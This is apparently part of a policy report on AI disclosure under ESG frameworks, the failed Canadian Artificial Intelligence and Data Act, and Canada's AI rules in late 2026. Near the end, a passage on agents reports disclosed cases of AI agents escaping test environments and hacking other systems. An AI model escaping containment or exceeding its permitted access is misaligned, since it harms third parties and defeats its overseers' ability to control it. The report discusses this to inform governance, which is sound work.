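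Suppose 2,400 men and 1,600 women applied for jobs, and the tool shortlisted 432 men (18%) and 192 women (12%). At the men's rate it would have shortlisted 288 women, so 96 more would have had a chance at an interview. The company might leave this out of its report under financial materiality, but under double materiality the effect on the women would count even if it didn't affect the company's finances.

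Witzel and Bhargava describe ESG risks as "pre-financial", meaning that they tend to affect a company's accounts eventually. Some do, for instance when applicants rejected by a screening tool sue or a newspaper publishes the rejection figures. But an applicant rarely learns why the tool rejected her, so many harms of this kind could continue for years at no cost to the company.

The paper also mentions costs that one company imposes on the rest of the economy, which can lower the returns of other companies in an investor's portfolio. A pension fund that owns shares in hundreds of employers might care if all of them overlooked good candidates. Including these costs widens the test, but a harm still counts only if it eventually costs some investor money.

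The paper acknowledges these limits and argues for starting with financial materiality because the ISSB starts there. That is a defensible tactic, since a proposal that required the board to change its basic test would have had little chance of being adopted. But readers may expect more from the ESG label. CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, says ESG factors direct attention to human well-being and effects beyond the bottom line. A reader with that definition in mind could mistake the manufacturer's silence about the 96 women for good news.

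### Other frameworks for AI and ESG

Witzel and Bhargava build on earlier work by Henrik Skaug Sætra and James Brusseau. A group of Australian researchers and investors has since published a more detailed framework.

| Framework | Starting point | Main users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witzel and Bhargava | ISSB and SASB standards | Standard-setters, companies and investors | Questions for company reports |
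| Sætra | UN Sustainable Development Goals, then ESG | Company directors and managers | A statement of impacts and an action plan |
| Brusseau | Principles of AI ethics | Investors | Scores on nine indicators |
| Lee and colleagues | ESG topics and Australia's AI ethics principles | Investors | A rating from "Unacceptable" to "Strong" |

Under Sætra's protocol, a company describes its AI, states the main impacts, sets out the risks and opportunities, and writes an action plan. The protocol covers effects at different points in the supply chain, so it would suit the manufacturer, which bought its screening tool from someone else. Brusseau found existing ESG ratings inadequate for AI and proposed new indicators covering personal freedom, social well-being and technical trustworthiness. These would capture the harm to the rejected women better than financial materiality does, but companies would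 have to collect new data for indicators outside their usual reporting.

The Australian framework is the most practical of the four. For *Integrating ESG and AI*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) worked with the fund manager Alphinity to interview 28 companies across eight sectors. Of the companies they invited, 34% declined, some because they had done little with AI, so the sample probably makes companies look better prepared than they are. Even so, only 40% of those interviewed had internal policies on responsible AI, and most hadn't extended them to the whole AI supply chain. The companies consistently named data privacy and cybersecurity as the issues most material to AI. None raised human rights, which suggests that companies left to decide what is material will overlook some serious harms.

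An investor using the framework first looks at how an industry uses AI, then scores the company on 10 governance indicators, and finally works through 42 detailed questions. The first step includes a count, N, of how many of nine environmental and social topics a system affects, for better or worse:

- High impact: N is 8 or 9
- Medium impact: N is from 4 to 7
- Low impact: N is 3 or less

Suppose an analyst decides that the manufacturer's screening tool affects diversity, human rights, labour management and data privacy. The tool has a medium impact because it affects four topics. If the robots affect three topics (resource efficiency, labour management, and health and safety), they have a low impact, even though a robot can kill someone. The count measures how widely a system's effects spread but not how severe they are. The final level also depends on regulatory risk and the scope of the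 impact, which may correct some of these results.

### What the standard-setters did next

The ISSB issued the final version of its general standard, IFRS S1, in June 2023, two months before the CIGI paper appeared, but the paper used the March 2022 draft. The final version kept the draft's four areas and has no requirements specific to AI. Companies that apply it must disclose material information about any sustainability-related risks that could reasonably be expected to affect their prospects. These can include risks from AI, but S1 doesn't specify which features of its AI a company should measure.

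Such detail was more likely to appear in the SASB standards, but the ISSB began by updating those for other industries. It proposed full revisions of nine standards in July 2025 and three more in March 2026, with smaller changes to another 41, according to its *Enhancing the SASB Standards*. The full revisions mainly covered industries such as mining and food.

ISSB staff next recommended a full revision of the six technology and communications standards in *Priorities for the next phase of SASB enhancements* (2026). They cited investor demand and the widespread adoption of AI, including its effects on workers. The ISSB (2026) reported that all 12 of its members agreed with the recommendation on 22 July 2026.

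This gives Witzel and Bhargava part of what they asked for three years earlier. Staff attributed the choice to investors, and there is no sign that the CIGI paper influenced it. The board has not yet decided what technology companies will have to disclose about AI.

The decision also leaves out manufacturers. Because most large companies would soon use AI, the authors had wanted AI topics that applied across industries. ISSB staff considered revising one or more subjects across all 77 standards and named AI as a candidate, but advised against doing so. They had struggled to get good feedback when earlier proposals affected many industries at once, and they thought it risky to add a topic before reviewing how each standard describes its industry. Those are sound practical reasons, but a hiring tool can discriminate as easily at a manufacturer as at a software company. Staff said lessons from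 the technology sector could inform later updates in other sectors. The board's next work plan is due to begin in 2028.

The ISSB has a separate project to set disclosure requirements on nature. According to the ISSB's *Human Capital*, its work on the workforce was still at the research stage in November 2026, when members discussed what basic terms mean. That work might eventually cover some effects of AI on employees. In *ISSB amends IFRS S2 moves to natural capital standards*, an article from the accountants' institute ICAEW, the board's vice-chair, Jingdong Hua, said that companies need to disclose information only when it is financially material.

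National regulators have been cautious too. The Canadian Sustainability Standards Board issued a Canadian version of S1 as a voluntary standard in December 2024. That month the Canadian Securities Administrators, which brings together the provincial regulators, published guidance on how existing securities law applies to AI and told companies to make their AI disclosures specific and avoid boilerplate. In April 2025 the regulators paused work on a mandatory climate disclosure rule, which made a mandatory AI rule through the same route less likely. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had not adopted specific AI disclosure rules by mid-2026, according to The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026).

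### What companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026

American companies started disclosing AI risk under the general duty to describe material risks in their annual reports. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* found that the share of S&P 500 companies doing so rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025. An earlier Conference Board count (2025), covering filings up to mid-August, put the 2025 figure at 72%. Disclosure rose similarly among large European companies, according to The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026).

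This supports the authors' view that AI risk can be material, and is much stronger evidence for it than one bad day for Google. It also weakens their case that companies need an ESG standard before they will report that risk. But a company can copy a warning about bias and inaccurate chatbots into its annual report without testing any of its models. In *What Corporate America Fears About AI*, the lawyer Andrew R. Lee describes the drafting of risk factors as inherently defensive and often influenced by what other companies write.

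There is much less evidence of oversight. The Conference Board found that 51% of S&P 500 companies disclosed technology skills among their directors, but under 3% disclosed AI expertise. Morrison (2026) reports in *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* that the shareholder adviser ISS reviewed more than 3,000 American companies and found that only 245, or about 8%, disclosed any board oversight of AI.

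Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) gives a higher figure for oversight by a board or committee, 40% of 2,972 companies worldwide. The two counts measure different things, because ISS reviewed the documents that companies send to shareholders before annual meetings, while the foundation and UNESCO also used annual reports, websites and companies' survey answers. The foundation and UNESCO also favoured companies with high market values and many employees, which are more likely to have a committee for AI.

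Their other results are closer to the details that Witzel and Bhargava want companies to publish. While 43.7% of the companies publicly described an AI strategy, only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. About 72% reported no impact assessment of their AI. Of the 28% that did, 11% had assessed environmental effects and 7% effects on human rights, or roughly 3% and 2% of all the companies.

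These figures may understate what companies do internally. A language model extracted answers from public documents only when the evidence was explicit, and analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample. A company that tests its hiring tool every month but never discloses the tests would look the same as one that has never tested it. Investors also have difficulty telling the two apart.

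## Preparing for regulation: Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and generative AI

Canada tried to pass a law that would require companies to test their AI systems. The federal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) on 16 June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. BLG's *Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2022) explained that most of the bill dealt with privacy and reworked a bill from 2020. The AI part was new, and Tessono and colleagues complained that it came as a surprise, with no public consultation.

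### What AIDA would have required of a company

AIDA would have applied to businesses that designed, developed, supplied or ran AI systems in trade between provinces or countries. Most of its duties would have depended on whether a system was "high impact", which each company would have decided for itself. The table shows how these duties would have applied to the fictional manufacturer from the ESG example, whose résumé-screening tool shortlists women at two-thirds the rate of men.

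| Step | Duty under the bill | What the manufacturer would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Classify | Decide whether the system is high impact | Classify the tool as high impact if the regulations cover hiring |
| 2. Reduce risks | Identify, assess and mitigate risks of harm or biased output | Find out why the tool favours men and correct it |
| 3. Monitor | Check that staff follow the safeguards and that they work | Recalculate both shortlisting rates after each hiring round |
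| 4. Keep records | Record the safeguards and the reasons for the classification | File the test results and the changes made |
| 5. Publish | Put a plain-language description on a public website | Explain what the tool does and what safeguards it has |
| 6. Notify | Tell the minister if the system causes, or is likely to cause, material harm | Report serious harm to applicants |

AIDA defined "biased output" as unjustified differences in treatment on grounds such as sex or race, whether or not they cost the company money. It would have covered a harm that a report based on financial materiality can leave out. But the public description didn't have to include test results, so a rejected applicant could have read it without learning how much worse women did than men.

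A company that breached these duties would have faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. The maximum would have risen to $25 million or 5% for three more serious offences: knowingly using illegally obtained personal information to build or run an AI system, knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that causes serious harm, and releasing one to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss. Individuals who committed these offences could also have gone to prison.

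Fines on this scale would have changed what investors needed to know. If the manufacturer had revenue of $500 million, the maximum fine of 3% would have been $15 million, or 37.5% of its $40 million profit. The discrimination claims in the earlier example came to only 0.5% of profit. A court might have imposed far less than the maximum, but the bias would have been much harder to dismiss as immaterial.

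The bill left a lot to later regulations, including the definition of "high impact", the method for assessing risks and the system of smaller administrative penalties. In March 2023 the government published a companion document to explain its plans. The legal commentary *The AIDA companion document* welcomed the explanation because the bill had left so many core concepts undefined.

Witzel and Bhargava summarised the duties in *AI-Related Risk* without taking a side on the bill. They complained that AI regulation in general had not "stimulated much in the way of practical implementation", and wrote that good governance has to go further than compliance.

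### The minister as regulator

The minister of innovation, science and industry would have enforced AIDA. The minister could have delegated the work to an AI and Data Commissioner, but the commissioner would have been a senior official in the minister's own department. If the minister had reasonable grounds to suspect that a company had breached the act, the minister could have ordered it to arrange an audit.

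The same department funds technology companies, and in 2022 Witzel asked how it could be an "impartial enforcer" of rules on its own clients. Tessono and colleagues quote the objection and credit it to Witzel alone, so it isn't evidence of Bhargava's view. The objection is hard to dismiss as self-interest, since NuEnergy.ai had a pilot with that department by August 2022.

Other critics agreed with her. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told a parliamentary committee that the regulator should not sit under a single ministry, though he admitted he didn't know how best to arrange it (openparliament.ca). The Dais' *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* suggested that Parliament appoint the commissioner. Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau (2023) warned in their CIGI opinion piece, *AI regulation should not be a blank cheque for government*, that a minister who also wrote the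 rules would be "judge, jury and executioner".

Canada already had a better model in the Commissioner of Competition, who enforces competition law without reporting directly to a minister, as Tessono and colleagues pointed out. They proposed giving similar independence to the privacy commissioner or to a tribunal.

They also objected that AIDA exempted federal institutions. Their examples of government misuse included the RCMP's unlawful use of Clearview AI, a facial recognition service. *Planned Obsolescence*, a submission from the public-interest technology law clinic CIPPIC, also called for the law to cover the public sector. AIDA would therefore not have governed how two of NuEnergy.ai's main clients, the RCMP and the benefits department, used AI. Federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, but Tessono and colleagues argued that the directive requiring it gives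 people no recourse when a system harms them.

### The case for passing the bill quickly

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of AI regulation and a member of the government's AI advisory council, urged Parliament to enact AIDA as soon as possible because AI could cause significant harm (*Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology*, 2023). In the newspaper article *AI regulation in Canada is moving forward*, Hadfield, Arai and Gazendam praised the bill's "agile" framework but accepted that much work remained.

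"Agile" and "blank cheque" both describe ministers' power to change regulations faster than Parliament can amend an act. That speed is useful when the technology changes every few months, but it is a concern if the minister also promotes the industry. An independent regulator would have eased much of that concern while keeping most of the benefit.

Some opponents thought the bill was beyond repair. A joint statement published by the digital rights group OpenMedia, whose signatories included Tessono and Lévesque, called it "fundamentally broken" and said it put narrow industry interests ahead of human rights. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) opposed it because he wanted Canada to wait and follow larger trading partners such as the United States and the United Kingdom.

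In its companion document, the government expected AIDA to take effect no earlier than 2025, because officials first had to consult on the regulations and write them. Working rules would therefore have taken time even if the bill had passed quickly. But the critics' main demands, apart from applying the bill to government, needed only modest changes to the text, so there was a reasonable case for amending and passing it.

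### Amendments and the end of the bill

The House of Commons completed second reading on 24 April 2023 and sent the bill to its industry and technology committee. That autumn the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, wrote to the committee with proposed amendments. They named seven uses of AI as high impact:

- decisions about employment
- decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, and at what price
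- processing biometric information
- moderating and recommending content online
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and tribunals
- policing

The manufacturer's screening tool would clearly have fallen under the first. The amendments also covered general-purpose systems, such as the models behind chatbots, which the 2022 text had not addressed separately. *Gowling WLG Primer on AI Regulation in Canada* (Guilmain, Wagner and Antaki, 2024) gave these systems their own chapter, along with machine-learning models and the "accountability framework" that companies would have needed. That framework closely resembled the written governance framework Bhargava recommends.

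None of this became law, because Bill C-27 was still in committee when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, which ended the session and every unfinished government bill. AIDA had spent nearly three years in Parliament without producing "a single enforceable rule", Stevenson and da Mota write in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*. They question whether a single AI law was the right approach and would rather coordinate existing rules.

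In *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) argue that the government tied the bill too closely to economic development and missed a series of opportunities, delaying the bill until it died. The prorogation was the immediate cause of its death, but a bill with broader support might have left committee before then.

AIDA never became law, which complicates Bhargava's advice to prepare before legislation arrives. The advice is sound for work that is useful without a law. A company that listed its AI systems and compared shortlisting rates for men and women would have found the bias anyway. The advice is much weaker for early compliance with a draft, such as reorganising paperwork around AIDA's definitions.

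### Bhargava on generative AI

Generative AI produces text, images or other content. ChatGPT, the best-known example, gained more than 100 million users in its first two months, according to Communitech. In 2024 Bhargava told Communitech, "Every organization should have a policy and framework on how AI is used." Even organisations that have never bought an AI system have reason to adopt a policy, because an employee can paste a client's file into a free chatbot. A useful policy would specify which tools staff may use, what information they may enter and who checks the output.

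He also said that AI raises questions about existential risks as well as everyday ones such as unfair treatment, and that his firm aimed to address both. The firm's software is much better suited to the everyday risks, since a good trust score wouldn't show whether a very capable system could cause a catastrophe.

Bhargava's third point was that AI developers should not be the only ones to assess their products. Canada's voluntary code for generative AI, which the government launched in September 2023, is partly consistent with this view. Companies that sign it commit to six outcomes: accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight and robustness. Those that develop advanced systems for public use also agree to have third parties audit the systems before release. In October 2023, Bhargava's company, NuEnergy.ai, began selling independent reviews of AI codes of conduct, so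 the code also suited his business.

The government intended the code as a stopgap until AIDA took effect. The code has no penalties, and companies can decline to sign it.

### From a "smart digital librarian" to agents

Witzel and Bhargava were not very worried about generative AI itself in 2023. In *AI-Related Risk* they compared ChatGPT to a "smart digital librarian", meaning that it gathers and combines what others have written but doesn't think up anything new. They saw nothing superhuman in current AI "that should enable it to escape human control and direction", and thought the danger came mostly from poor management. They called generative AI a "trickier challenge" because of the vast data behind it, but argued that developers could still control which data a model received.

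The librarian comparison was already misleading in 2023. A librarian finds a document that exists, whereas a language model generates text from patterns it learned in training. Unless a developer connects it to a search tool, it doesn't look anything up, which is one reason it can describe a book that nobody wrote.

The comparison fits agents even less well. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools to do things like run code, send messages or buy things. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems.

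Those cases count against the claim that current AI shouldn't be able to escape human control, at least if it is applied to systems built since 2023. They are weaker evidence against the paper's account of where the danger comes from. To leave a test environment, an agent needs enough hacking skill and a weakness in the barriers around it, not a "mystical capacity", in the paper's phrase. Fixing that weakness is a job for the people in charge, but as agents become more skilled, those people will have to manage them much better to contain them.

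Besides its training data, an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, its tools and the accounts it can open, so controlling the data isn't enough. An organisation that follows Bhargava's method would also need to ask trust questions about these, such as whether the agent can spend money without approval and how quickly staff can shut it down. The organisation would learn little about either from an average score for fairness and privacy.

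AIDA would also have left a gap here. Hadfield wanted the bill passed but told the committee that it focused on harms to individuals and that the thinking behind it was "still five years ago" on autonomous agents, according to openparliament.ca. The bill defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. An agent that broke into another company's computers might not have caused harm under that definition.

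### What the law requires in late 2026

Canada still has no comprehensive AI law. Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. The law firm Miller Thomson concluded that the strategy doesn't envisage such a law for now and that AIDA is unlikely to return. The firm wrote that businesses that had been waiting for rules before investing in AI governance now face a longer wait.

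*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) focuses mainly on adoption and aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. It identifies low trust and low AI literacy as the main constraints on adoption, citing a study that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems. Coutinho and Potts (2026) reply in *Building Trust through Governance* that 75% of Canadians in the same study said AI needed better regulation. Training may help people use a chatbot, but it does not protect them from a biased hiring tool.

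The proposal closest to Bhargava's work is a "Canada Trusted AI Certification program", which CPA Ontario's *Canada's National AI Strategy* describes as a way to help Canadians identify trustworthy products. Coutinho and Potts want it to require an assessment of each product's ethical impact. Its designers would also have to decide who pays the assessors, a problem that already affects private trust scores.

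Two bills followed the strategy in June 2026. Bill C-34 would require social media platforms and AI chatbots to act responsibly, and would ban social media accounts for children under 16. Bill C-36 would replace the federal privacy law for businesses and recognise privacy as a fundamental right, but Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* notes that the bill contains nothing like AIDA. Lifshitz and Crimi's *Watch the North* puts the maximum penalties under the two bills at $10 million to $20 million or 3% to 5% of worldwide revenue.

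C-34 has revived one of the arguments over AIDA. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist objects that C-34 leaves dozens of key issues to future regulations. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada called the bill a good first step but said its effect would depend on the details (insauga, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, 2026). MediaPolicy.ca reported in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) that the House of Commons heritage committee was still studying the bill in early December.

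| Rule or practice | Who it concerns | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments automating administrative decisions | Mandatory |
| Federal and provincial privacy laws | Businesses that use personal information, including to train AI | Mandatory |
| Human rights laws | Employers and service providers, with or without AI | Mandatory |
| Quebec's rule on automated decisions | Organisations that use personal information to make decisions with no human involved | Mandatory; they must tell the person affected |
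| Ontario's rule on job advertisements | Employers with 25 or more staff | Mandatory since January 2026; they must disclose AI screening |
| Bill C-34 | Social media platforms and AI chatbots | Proposed |
| Bill C-36 | Businesses that handle personal information | Proposed |
| Generative AI code, NIST framework and ISO 42001 | Any organisation that chooses them | Voluntary |
| Governance frameworks, trust scores and outside assessments | Most private organisations | Voluntary |

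Existing laws can still apply to AI. The federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation into OpenAI in April 2023 over a complaint that it had used personal information without consent, according to Torys' *Guide to artificial intelligence regulation in Canada* (2023). But these laws mostly let a regulator or a victim act after something has gone wrong. If the manufacturer is in Ontario, it must tell applicants that AI screens their résumés and may be liable if the tool discriminates, but no AI law requires it to test the tool before using it.
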